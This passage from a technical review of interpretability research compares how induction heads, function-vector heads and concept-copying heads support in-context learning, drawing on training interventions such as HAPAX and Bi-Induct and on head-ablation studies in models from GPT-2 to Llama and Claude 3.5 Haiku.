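With ordinary prompts, the two smaller models performed similarly. When the answer was missing from the examples, the HAPAX model did better on 26 of the 28 tasks with a statistically significant difference. In the larger pair, it did better on all 29 such tasks.

The second column of results may exaggerate the HAPAX model's advantage. When the examples omit the right answer, a model can copy only wrong ones, and HAPAX trains a model to avoid repeating what came before. In judging whether a text is positive or negative, the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model fell from 64.6 to 2.7 percent when the right answer was missing, while the HAPAX model rose from 17.4 to 36.8. Understanding the task should not, by itself, make a model improve when its examples become less informative.

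Tasks with many possible answers give a fairer comparison, because the right answer rarely appears in the examples. On the eight translation tasks, the HAPAX model scored 6.1 percent and the ordinary model 4.3 percent, with either kind of prompt. On four tasks about word forms and meanings, including past tenses and plurals, the HAPAX model scored about 40 percent and the ordinary model about 30. The HAPAX model kept its abstractive abilities on these tasks as well, though the translation scores are too low to show much.

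The two kinds of learning also happen at different times. In two further runs with different random seeds, the ordinary model's token-loss difference peaked at step 1,600. In both kinds of model, abstractive accuracy with the answer kept out of the examples stayed below 3 percent until step 3,000 and then rose. So the ordinary model gained abstractive abilities well after its phase change, and the HAPAX model gained them at about the same time without a phase change.

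### What the jump in token loss measures

In the HAPAX model, the token-loss difference never made its sudden jump. In the two further runs, it stayed near zero at first, then became negative, so the model predicted later tokens worse than earlier ones. This makes sense for a model that has learned to avoid repetition, because later tokens repeat earlier text more often.

Şahin and colleagues then calculated the token-loss difference using only texts in which induction could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. On these texts, the ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared as well, and the two models no longer differed significantly. The jump that Olsson and colleagues saw therefore seems to come mostly from tokens that repeat an earlier pair.

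This result supports part of the 2022 proposal. If most of the jump comes from predicting repeated pairs, induction heads are a natural explanation, even in a model with a billion parameters and MLP layers. The result also makes the rival explanation less likely for this measure, at least if the other circuits do something unrelated to repetition. But it doesn't identify the heads responsible, because any other circuit that exploits repeated text would lose its training signal too.

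The results count against the proposal as it applies to few-shot accuracy, because a model can develop abstractive abilities with much weaker induction and no phase change. This fits Yin and Steinhardt's finding that different heads matter for the two measures of in-context learning.

### What HAPAX leaves open

Training with HAPAX weakens induction heads but does not eliminate them. In the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80 percent at some point in training, compared with one in the HAPAX model. The two further runs of each method produced 8 and 9 such heads with ordinary training, and 1 and 2 with HAPAX. The induction heads that remained under HAPAX also copied less. In the main HAPAX model, six of the ten heads with the highest scores lowered the probability of the token they attended to.

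The HAPAX model still kept about a third of the ordinary model's accuracy on random sequences, so some of its abstractive ability could depend on the copying that remained. To reduce copying further, the researchers trained a stricter version that also treated tokens with similar embeddings as repeats, such as "National" with and without a space before it. This removed 52.5 percent of tokens from the loss, and the model's accuracy on random sequences was 89 percent lower than the ordinary model's.

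The stricter version comes closer to testing the looser induction rule. Accuracy on abstractive tasks fell to 10.9 percent with ordinary prompts and 12.8 percent with the answer kept out of the examples. The decline could mean that approximate matching helps with abstractive tasks, but training on less than half the tokens could also explain it, and this version had no random control. Translation accuracy rose to 7.9 percent, whereas we would expect it to fall if translation depended on the kind of matching that the method suppressed.

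When Şahin and colleagues removed the two strongest previous-token heads from the ordinary model, its few-shot accuracy fell to nearly zero, whereas the HAPAX model's accuracy declined more gradually as they removed such heads. The ordinary model may therefore rely on part of the induction circuit for tasks that another model can learn without it. But previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word, so this result does not show that the ordinary model needs induction itself.

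The main results come from one training run of each kind. The significance tests compare the two models' answers to the same questions, so they don't measure how much accuracy would vary between runs. The additional runs had the same overall pattern, but they used different hardware and numerical precision.

In one failed attempt, the team added a penalty for the attention pattern that the prefix-matching score measures. The scores fell, but the model could still copy random sequences because its heads learned to read the same information from neighbouring positions. In another, the team reset the weights of every head whose score passed 30 percent in a model with 160 million parameters. Training then produced about three times as many induction heads as usual. Training seems to produce some mechanism for copying as long as copying helps predict the text, and a low prefix-matching score does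 not guarantee that a model has stopped copying.

### Adding text that rewards copying

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite intervention. Their method, Bi-Induct, adds short copying exercises to ordinary training text. Each is 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. Some models were trained with the second half reversed, and others with a mixture of the two versions. At the start of training, an exercise came before half of the texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end.

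The researchers gave models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters extra training on copying, and compared each with a model trained only on natural text for the same number of updates. If stronger induction heads improve in-context learning, the models with the extra training should do better on few-shot tasks.

The exercises increased induction activity in the two smaller sizes. High-scoring heads appeared two or three layers earlier in the network, and slightly more heads had a positive score. The result reversed at 1 billion parameters, where the natural-text model's scores peaked higher and in earlier layers. In that model, 12 of the heads the researchers selected had a positive score, compared with 6 in the model trained on forward copying. Sabry and Belz say their method reliably increases induction activity, but it didn't in their largest models. They also measured the heads only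 at the end of training, so they can't tell from these results whether the heads formed sooner.

Few-shot performance did not reliably improve at any size. On 14 standard benchmarks, all the models scored about the same. The other test used 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing the first item in a list, with ten examples each. The table compares the models trained on natural text with those that also saw forward copying. To see how much each model relied on its induction heads, the researchers removed the highest-scoring head in every layer and, separately, the same number of random heads.

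| Size | Training | Few-shot accuracy | Change without top induction heads | Change without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | natural text | 5.3% | −22.6% | +17.0% |
| 0.13 billion | with copying | 4.1% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | natural text | 9.6% | −14.6% | −4.2% |
| 0.5 billion | with copying | 7.8% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | natural text | 20.0% | −19.5% | −4.0% |
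| 1 billion | with copying | 15.2% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The changes are relative to each model's own accuracy. At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model did best, even though ten of the 19 tasks involve choosing an item from a list in the prompt, where copying should help. The models trained on reversed copying and on the mixture scored 14.7 and 14.9 percent.

Removing induction heads reduced accuracy by a larger percentage in the natural-text models at every size. Sabry and Belz conclude that natural text produces a few heads that the model depends on, whereas the exercises spread the same work over more heads. Their controls weaken this conclusion at 0.5 billion parameters, where removing induction heads reduced accuracy by about 10 percentage points more than removing random heads in the natural-text model, and about 14 points more in the copying model. At 0.13 billion, accuracies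 are so low that removing random heads appeared to improve them by up to 17 percent, which suggests a lot of noise.

The results at 1 billion parameters are clearer, but a smaller drop could mean either that the model makes little use of induction or that other induction heads make up for the missing one, as in Singh and colleagues' small models. Removing all the induction heads together would help distinguish between these possibilities.

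The top induction heads also don't explain the whole advantage of natural text. Without them, the 1-billion-parameter model trained on natural text would still score about 16.1 percent, slightly more than the intact copying model. Part of the reason may be that the exercises replaced natural text during training. At every size, the copying models were worse at predicting ordinary text, although the gap in loss shrank from about 0.17 nats in the smallest models to 0.06 in the largest.

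Bi-Induct therefore gives no evidence that strengthening induction heads improves few-shot learning, but it is a weak test of whether the two are connected. The exercises consist of random tokens, so they train exact copying but not the matching of related words that the looser rule requires. They also didn't strengthen induction at the largest model size. The results do show that a model can contain heads with high induction scores without depending on them for the tasks researchers care about, whereas the 2022 proposal treated the two together.

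## Removing attention heads from trained models

Training experiments show what a model can learn with weaker or stronger induction heads. To find out which heads a trained model relies on, researchers remove (ablate) some of them and measure what gets worse. Two studies of large models seem to disagree about how much induction heads matter. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, found that removing a few percent of a model's heads could reduce its few-shot accuracy almost to guessing. Yin and Steinhardt found that, with one further control, removing induction heads mattered no more than removing random ones. Much of the disagreement comes from how each team designed its ablations.

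### Choices that can change the verdict

To remove a head, researchers must first choose a replacement for its output. Zero ablation, which sets the output to zero, can cause damage unrelated to the head's function. Suppose a head's output always falls between 9 and 11 and averages 10. Later layers were trained with values near 10, so a zero may disrupt them even if the variation carries no useful information. Mean ablation replaces the output with 10 every time, which removes only the variation. However, it can understate the head's importance because it leaves the constant part in place.

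*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) compared two ways of disabling induction heads in Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models. Both weakened the models' tendency to continue with the next item from earlier text, but making the heads attend equally to every position had a smaller effect than blocking their attention altogether.

Olsson and colleagues zeroed each head's output but left the attention patterns of all later heads unchanged. This pattern-preserving ablation measures the information a head passes on, but not its effect on where later heads attend. A previous-token head contributes to induction by changing where the induction head attends, so it can look unimportant in this test. A full ablation also lets the later attention patterns change.

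Removing any part of a network may do some harm, so researchers also remove random heads for comparison. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured copying by showing models 128 random tokens twice and calculating how much the loss fell the second time. In GPT-Neo-125M, removing a group of 32 heads that included the five strongest induction heads eliminated this gain. But removing 32 random heads, matched by layer, eliminated 97 percent of it, so we can't conclude that the group was special. In GPT-2 small, removing a similar group of 30 heads eliminated 95 percent of the gain, while removing random heads eliminated less than 3 percent.

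The results also depend on how in-context learning is measured. Olsson and colleagues found that ablating most heads other than induction heads increased the token-loss difference. For example, if an ablation raises the loss from 4.0 to 4.4 nats at the 50th token and from 3.6 to 3.8 at the 500th, the difference grows from 0.4 to 0.6, even though the model has become worse at both positions. This can happen because a model can predict some tokens either from its general knowledge of language or by copying earlier text. When an ablation damages that knowledge, copying can compensate more late in the text, where there is more to copy.

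### Small models

Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from their small models at many points in training, carrying out more than 50,000 ablations. From the start of the phase change to the end of training, induction heads appeared to account for almost all of the token-loss difference in the attention-only models. This makes it unlikely that such models later switch to another mechanism.

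In small models with MLPs, removing induction heads also reduced the token-loss difference. The researchers considered this only suggestive evidence that the heads were the main source of the difference. An MLP can process information that a head has brought from earlier in the text, so removing the head also prevents the MLP from using that information. The ablation therefore doesn't show how much each contributes. Removing one head at a time can also miss overlap between heads, as Singh and colleagues' toy model showed.

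These ablations did not cover the six larger models or measure few-shot accuracy.

### Few-shot tasks in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova tested few-shot accuracy in Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They calculated each head's prefix-matching score on 50 random tokens repeated four times. They then removed the 1 or 3 percent of heads with the highest scores (about 10 or 31 heads in Llama) by mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over ordinary English text. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from each layer.

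In one task, the model had to label a four-letter sequence "Foo" if it repeated two letters, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if the letters were random. In another, it had to distinguish pairs like "grape shark", a fruit and an animal, from pairs like "couch soldier", a piece of furniture and a profession. The labels have no meaning of their own, so without examples the models could only guess and were right about half the time. These are their accuracies with ten examples:

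| Model and task | Intact | Without 1% induction heads | Without 1% random heads | Without 3% induction heads | Without 3% random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repeated letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| InternLM, repeated letters | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM, word pairs | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

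The largest loss from removing 1 percent of heads was 31.6 percentage points, on repeated letters in Llama. The effect varied widely between tasks and models, but removing induction heads did more harm than removing random heads in every row.

Exact matching on the current token cannot solve these tasks. When the model has to answer, the current token is a colon, and a label follows each earlier colon, so the strict induction rule leads to both labels without indicating which is right. In the word-pair task, the researchers also left out examples that shared a word with the question. They conclude that induction heads match more loosely, by category or pattern.

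To test this, the researchers left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same kind. In the letter tasks, this mainly hid the labels after earlier colons. Blocking 1 percent of Llama's heads reduced accuracy on repeated letters to 65.3 percent, almost as much as removing them did. In InternLM, blocking 3 percent reduced it to 61.2 percent, compared with 72.5 percent when the heads were removed. A blocked head still has to attend somewhere, so it may pass on misleading information that mean ablation would not add.

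This experiment shows that the heads need access to those positions. But any head that infers the task from the labels would need them too, so the experiment doesn't establish that the heads carry out induction.

Crosbie and Shutova also used ordinary language tasks and measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. On a task that asks whether a sentence is subjective, removing 1 percent of Llama's heads cut this improvement by 63.8 percent if they were induction heads and by 11.8 percent if they were chosen at random. Among the tasks where examples helped Llama, only hate speech detection showed no clear difference between removing induction heads and removing random ones. The researchers note that their experiments cannot show whether other mechanisms also contribute.

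### How researchers find function-vector heads

A head with a high prefix-matching score may also do something else that few-shot tasks depend on. Yin and Steinhardt therefore compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task shown in the examples. They studied 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

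They identified function-vector heads by a form of activation patching that Todd and colleagues had introduced. For each task and each head, they did the following:

1. They recorded the head's average output on correct prompts, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt".
2. They shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task, as in "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt".
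3. They ran the model on the shuffled prompt, replaced the head's output with the average from the correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

The function-vector score on one prompt is therefore

score = P(right answer, with the head's output replaced) − P(right answer, without the replacement)

If the replacement raises the probability of "Cairo" from 0.05 to 0.20, the head scores 0.15. The researchers averaged this score over 100 prompts per task, with ten examples in each prompt. In the ablation experiments, they used 26 tasks to find the heads and 19 others to test the effect of removing them.

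They also checked whether these heads' output was enough to trigger a task. They added up the average outputs of the 2 percent of heads with the highest function-vector scores and inserted the sum into the residual stream a third of the way through the model. In most models, though not in Pythia 2.8B, this restored most of the accuracy lost by shuffling the answers. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) uses a related test that takes the vector from a single few-shot prompt and inserts it into a prompt with no examples.

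Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly different. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2 percent for both induction score and function-vector score, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. Function-vector heads tend to be in slightly later layers. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the induction heads ranked about as high for function-vector score.

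### Ablation with exclusion

Because of this correlation, removing the heads with the highest induction scores may also remove some that encode the task. Yin and Steinhardt first removed between 1 and 20 percent of heads by mean ablation without correcting for this. Removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, in line with Crosbie and Shutova's results. Removing function-vector heads reduced it even more.

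They then repeated the experiment with exclusion. When removing induction heads, they kept every head in the top 2 percent by function-vector score and removed the next-highest-scoring induction heads instead. They applied the same rule in reverse when removing function-vector heads.

Yin and Steinhardt also removed heads of each type while leaving in place those that scored highly as the other type. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads this way reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. They report that their findings also held when they set a head's output to zero or replaced it with the output of another, randomly chosen head.

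The token-loss difference gave the opposite ranking. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced it more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as the models grew. In the smallest models, removing either group had no more effect than removing random heads. Olsson and colleagues found otherwise in small attention-only models, but Yin and Steinhardt's models had MLPs and the ablation methods differed, so the reason for the discrepancy is unclear.

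Crosbie and Shutova did not check whether the heads they removed were also function-vector heads. Their results could therefore come from induction, from heads that encode the task, or from heads that do both. In their tasks, the answer was always one of the labels in the prompt, so these tasks may depend more on copying than Yin and Steinhardt's do.

### Why the two measures disagree

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exclusion experiment on models of about 3 billion parameters. It found the same two rankings, and also measured how the damage varied with position in the text. Removing function-vector heads raised the loss early in the text and the effect then largely levelled off, while removing induction heads did more damage further into the text.

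The token-loss difference cancels out any damage that is equal at both positions. Suppose removing function-vector heads adds 0.20 nats of loss at both the 50th and the 500th token, while removing induction heads adds 0.05 nats at the 50th and 0.15 at the 500th. The difference doesn't change in the first case and falls by 0.10 in the second, even though removing induction heads increases the loss less at both positions.

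In Kapl and colleagues' ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, removing function-vector heads also raised the loss more than removing induction heads did, even late in the text, but removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. A head with a larger effect on the token-loss difference therefore doesn't necessarily matter more for prediction overall.

Induction heads matter more later in a text, presumably because longer texts contain more to repeat. Şahin and colleagues found that the jump in the token-loss difference during training comes mostly from repeated pairs of tokens. Copying helps less with abstractive few-shot tasks.

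### What exclusion might hide

Ablation tests that exclude heads with high function-vector scores may miss the most capable induction heads. A head that matches related words, as in the looser induction rule, could plausibly have a high function-vector score too, so the test would leave it in place. If such heads contribute most to the model's performance, removing the other induction heads would have little effect.

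This objection is weaker for the seven models with no overlap, where exclusion protected some lower-scoring induction heads but none of the top 2 percent. However, the prefix-matching score measures attention on random tokens, so the heads best at looser matching may not have the highest scores. Ranking heads by how well they match related words would test the objection more directly.

The two scores also measure different things. Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads for their effect on few-shot answers, and induction heads for where they attend. Function-vector heads will therefore tend to affect few-shot accuracy more, even on new tasks. This may exaggerate the gap between the groups, but it doesn't explain why induction heads mattered no more than random heads.

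### Redundancy and model size

Another possibility is that other heads make up for the missing ones. Wang found an example of this in three sizes of GPT-2. Wang used a measure based on Elhage and colleagues' composition scores to divide each model's heads into groups whose members are well placed to read one another's output. The table shows how much of the gain from seeing random tokens a second time disappeared when Wang removed either the five strongest induction heads or the group containing most or all of them.

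| Model | Heads in group | Five induction heads removed | Whole group removed | Random heads removed, matched by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% |

A value above 100 percent means the model predicts the tokens worse the second time than the first. Someone who removed only the top five heads from GPT-2 medium might conclude that induction heads hardly contribute to copying random tokens, even though that behaviour defines them.

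Two things complicate the comparison. Five heads are 3.5 percent of all heads in GPT-2 small but only 0.7 percent in GPT-2 large. The groups also include heads other than spare induction heads. In GPT-2 small, one of these is a previous-token head that feeds the induction heads, so removing it can stop them from working.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested a more selective set of heads in Pythia 410M. Removing six heads chosen by one method reduced copying accuracy by 43 percent, and removing all 11 heads that passed a screen for induction reduced it to zero. Removing just one head cut copying by half, even though it mostly attended to the first token in the text. Classifying heads by their main behaviour would not have identified it as an induction head.

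Those 11 heads are about 3 percent of the model's 384, and Yin and Steinhardt removed up to 20 percent. Spare induction heads are therefore unlikely to explain their result at the upper end of that range, unless the heads they excluded from removal could still do the copying. But function-vector heads might make up for missing induction heads on few-shot tasks, and the exclusion deliberately leaves the strongest of them in place. The experiment shows that large models can do few-shot tasks without most of their induction heads as long as these function-vector heads remain, but induction heads may still contribute in the intact model.

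Redundancy may also help explain why the gap between the effects of removing the two kinds of head grows with model size. In the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that larger models increasingly rely on the more complex function-vector mechanism, but function-vector scores did not rise steadily with model size and were highest in the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters. If larger models have more ways to compensate for missing induction heads, removing those heads would do less harm even if they contributed just as much in the intact model.

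### Function-vector heads that begin as induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through eight snapshots of training in each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many of the heads that became strong function-vector heads started with induction scores comparable to those of specialised induction heads. Their induction scores then declined as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no heads that changed in the other direction.

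One hypothesis is that a model first learns induction, a simpler mechanism, then converts some of its induction heads into more effective function-vector heads. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, which fits this idea. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so not all of them develop this way.

Alternatively, function-vector heads may combine induction with another mechanism. A head's induction score could then fall because its attention is split among several functions, even if it still performs induction. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely because removing function-vector heads outside the top 2 percent for induction still reduced accuracy substantially. The removed heads could still have performed some induction, though, since function-vector heads tend to have higher induction scores than most heads.

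The researchers suggest suppressing induction during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop. HAPAX comes close to this test. Its results suggest that models can learn abstractive tasks without a strong induction circuit, even if function-vector heads often develop from induction heads in ordinary training.

### Results from newer and differently trained models

The importance of induction heads also depends on how researchers build and train a model. Kapl and colleagues compared an ordinary 36-layer model with two alternatives trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One started with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly copying layers from the middle. The other passed its input through the same block of eight layers twice. With exclusion, removing larger shares of induction heads reduced both few-shot performance and the token-loss difference more in the two alternatives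 than in the ordinary model. In all three models, function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for few-shot performance.

In the model grown by copying layers, 10 of the 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. Copying multiplied the early induction heads, which may be why the finished model relied on them more. All three models had the same effective depth, so size alone does not determine how much a model relies on induction.

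*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) studied SpiritLM, a version of Llama 2 trained further on speech and text. The model was given examples of text with matching speech, then had to read a written sentence aloud. Zeroing the 50 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores on speech, about 5 percent of all heads, greatly reduced the model's ability to produce the right words. Zeroing 50 random heads had only a small effect.

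The examples and the target sentence had no words in common, so the model couldn't succeed by copying whole words. It could still have reused shorter sounds, because each speech token covers only 25 milliseconds. The study did not control for function-vector heads, so it leaves open the same question as Crosbie and Shutova's.

Another reason for caution is that removing an MLP can do as much harm as removing an induction head. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) zeroed the strongest induction head in each of eight small open models, then compared the effect on a copying task with the effect of removing 24 random heads one at a time. Removing the induction head did significantly more harm than removing random heads in OPT-125M, Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP from the same layer did about as much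 harm as removing the induction head, or more. In Pythia 70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head.

Removing an MLP can make a model much worse at copying earlier tokens, even though an MLP cannot look up an earlier token by itself. The removal may damage information that the copying circuit needs, or disrupt the model's predictions more generally. A large drop in performance after removing an attention head likewise shows that the model depends on that head, but further experiments are needed to determine what the head does.

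## What heads in larger models match and copy

To test the looser induction rule, [A*][B*] … [A] → [B], researchers have looked for heads that match similar as well as identical text. The first candidates came from the work that proposed the rule.

### Three heads in a model with 13 billion parameters

Olsson and colleagues described three heads from their largest model. One copies text literally. In the *Harry Potter* passage, it attends to earlier mentions of "Dursley" and "Potters" and predicts the names again.

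Another head helps to translate between English, French and German. At each step, it attends to the word in the earlier version that should be translated next. Its attention jumps around rather than moving forward one token at a time, as it would in exact copying, because the languages differ in word order and in how many tokens a word takes. The head does not always raise the probability of the right translation directly, and the researchers guess that later layers have to process its output first.

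The last head matches lines that follow the same template. The researchers wrote lines of text that each followed one of four templates and ended in a colon and the template's number. At the colon after "January bird", the head mostly attended to the line "April fish", which follows the same template, and not to "grey bird", which shares a word. On a range of similar problems, about 65 percent of its attention from the colons went to correct positions. If the four templates are equally common, a head that attended equally to all the earlier labels would put about 25 percent of its attention on correct ones.

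All three heads also pass the test on repeated random tokens. The copying score in this table measures how much a head raises the probability of the token it attends to.

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Template sorting | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Olsson and colleagues suggest two reasons why the same head might both copy text literally and match more abstract patterns. Literal copying could be a special case of a more general algorithm, just as repeating an English sentence is a translation from English into English. Or the head might copy literally when it reads the embeddings, and match more abstractly when it reads what earlier layers have added, such as a representation shared by an English word and its French translation.

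These examples show that an induction head can match more than identical tokens, but not how common this is. The model has 1,600 heads, and the researchers picked these three because they did something interesting. They call the examples anecdotal and rate them only as evidence of plausibility. They also did not ablate the heads, so we don't know how much of the model's translation depends on them. They considered only heads that copy random tokens, so they would have missed any that copy only meaningful words.

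### A test for copying whole words

Feucht and colleagues looked for heads of that kind by testing every head in four models: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. They reasoned that a head that copies a whole word should help the model predict the word's second token as well as its first. Their test uses activation patching. Suppose the word is "waxwing", which consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing":

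1. The clean prompt contains a string of random tokens ending in "bar", followed by "waxwing". After a line break, the same random tokens appear again, followed by "w".
2. The corrupted prompt has different random tokens before the line break, so there is no earlier "waxwing" to copy.
3. The researchers run the model on the corrupted prompt, but replace one head's output at the final "bar" with its output from the clean prompt. They then measure how much the probability of "ax" rises after "w".

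From the position of "bar", "w" is the next token and "ax" is the "next-next" token. A head that copies only the next token would pass on "w", which the corrupted prompt already contains. If the head's output makes "ax" more likely, it has probably carried information about the rest of the word. The score for each head is an average over 1,024 names and phrases:

concept-copying score = average of [P(second token, with the head's output replaced) − P(second token, without the replacement)]

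For the token-copying score, the researchers put random tokens in place of the word and measured the effect on the very next token.

A head could also raise the probability of "ax" by copying a list of several upcoming tokens, whatever they are. To check this, the researchers measured the effect on the token after next when the tokens were random. In all four models, the largest effects were at most a third as large as with real names.

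The two scores pick out largely different heads. They were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b and negatively correlated in the other three models. Individual heads have tiny effects. The strongest concept-copying head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by 0.11 percentage points, about ten times as much as the next strongest head. Researchers can use the score to rank heads, but they need other experiments to determine whether those heads matter.

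### Where the heads attend in "windowpane"

Llama-2-7b splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When a text contains "in the windowpane" and later repeats "in the", token-copying heads attend to "window", the token that comes next in the phrase. Concept-copying heads attend to "ane", the end of the word.

Attending to "ane" makes sense because a transformer processes text from left to right. The whole word is available only at "ane", since at "window" the model can at best predict that "pane" will follow. Earlier research had also found that models tend to store the meaning of a word or name at its last token. Copying token by token takes three lookups, one each for "window", "p" and "ane". A concept induction head can fetch the meaning of the whole word in one lookup, but the model then has to turn that meaning back into tokens.

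Feucht and colleagues confirmed the pattern by measuring each head's attention to the last token of a name that was about to recur. In Llama-2-7b, this attention correlated with the concept-copying score (r = 0.44), while attention to the next token correlated with the token-copying score (r = 0.63). A few heads copy both tokens and concepts. The third-strongest token-copying head in Llama-2-7b also attends to a last token, "ane", so some heads may copy the next unit, whatever its size.

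### Removing one route at a time

To see what each group of heads contributes, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten words followed by a second list, such as the same words in English translation. The model had to supply the tenth item. They then removed the heads with the highest token-copying or concept-copying scores by mean ablation. These are the results for Llama-2-7b:

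| Task | Without token-copying heads | Without concept-copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | fails | little change |
| Copying English words | little change | little change |
| Capitalising words | little change | little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | little change | large drop |

Each group of heads is a control for the other. If the damage came only from removing many heads, both ablations should harm the same tasks. Copying English words survives either ablation because the model can either repeat the tokens or recall the word. The separation was weaker for single-token words, where the next token is also the end of the word.

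Removing token-copying heads also changed how the models copied whole sentences. With 32 of these heads removed, Llama-2-7b turned "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines" and left out "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression, but the other three models made mistakes in the code. The researchers chose to remove 32 heads because this produced paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether, so these examples do not measure how often removing heads leads to paraphrasing.

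The results were less clear in other models. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept-copying heads also reduced accuracy on nonsense tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token-copying heads also hurt performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms, and removing 32 of them made the model's paraphrases much worse. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this. They point out that Pythia trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others, so its two kinds of head may not have fully separated. Snapshots of OLMo-2-7b during training fit this idea, since some of its strongest concept-copying heads began with high token-copying scores. Pythia's snapshots show the pattern less clearly.

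### Meaning or task?

The ablations leave a possible confound. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score also has by far the highest function-vector score. To translate a word, a model needs information about both the word and the target language. Removing this head could therefore damage translation even if the head encoded only the task.

Another patching experiment separates the two. Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b one prompt for translating "child" from Spanish into Italian and another for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. They moved the outputs of the top 80 concept-copying heads from the Spanish prompt to the Japanese one. The model then tended to produce the Chinese word for "child", so the heads had carried the meaning but not the language. When they moved the outputs of function-vector heads from a French–English prompt to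 a German–Russian one, the model translated the original word into English instead of Russian.

The contrast between concept-copying heads and function-vector heads varies with the languages. Patching function-vector outputs from the Spanish–Italian prompt into the Japanese–Chinese one did not make the model answer in Italian. Function-vector patching worked best on the same set of languages where concept patching worked worst. Still, patching the outputs of concept-copying heads changed which word the model translated, which should not have happened if those heads only encoded the task.

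*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) adds support from Llama-3.1-8B, where the heads with the largest effects on translation are mostly the same across language pairs. We would expect this if the heads pass on meanings that are not specific to any one language.

The weights also show a difference in what the two groups copy. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added together the OV matrices of the 80 strongest concept-copying heads in Llama-2-7b:

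L = Σ_h W_OV^h

Multiplying a residual stream vector by L keeps the kind of information these heads pass on. The researchers tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, where the nearest word should be Beijing. Accuracy was 80 percent after multiplying by L and 47 percent with the original vectors. Matrices from token-copying heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Both kinds of matrix worked for plural nouns, which differ from the singular in meaning as well as spelling.

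### Richer matching with ordinary copying

Concept-copying heads differ from token-copying heads in what they copy. Other studies have found heads that copy in the ordinary way but attend based on more information.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to explain attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximate the residual stream as a sum of features, directions that each tend to be active for one recognisable thing, such as a rhyme or a type of name. If feature m has direction f_m and strength a_m(i) at position i, the attention score splits into pairs of features:

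score_ij ≈ Σ_m Σ_n a_m(i) a_n(j) · f_mᵀ W_QK f_n

This resembles the expansion of the two-layer model's scores, with features in place of tokens. The researchers can then list the feature pairs that contribute most.

They applied the method to a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The relevant heads attended to "Sally" partly because it was a name and partly because a feature marked it as the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed that feature from the heads' keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted common names for aunts.

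In a version with "Aunt Mary Sue", the model had to predict "Sue" after "Aunt Mary". One pair of features matched the current "Mary" with the token that had followed the earlier "Mary", as the original circuit does. Another pair matched the same two tokens because both were part of an aunt's name. The two pairs contributed separately to the same score, so one head can use both literal and looser matching.

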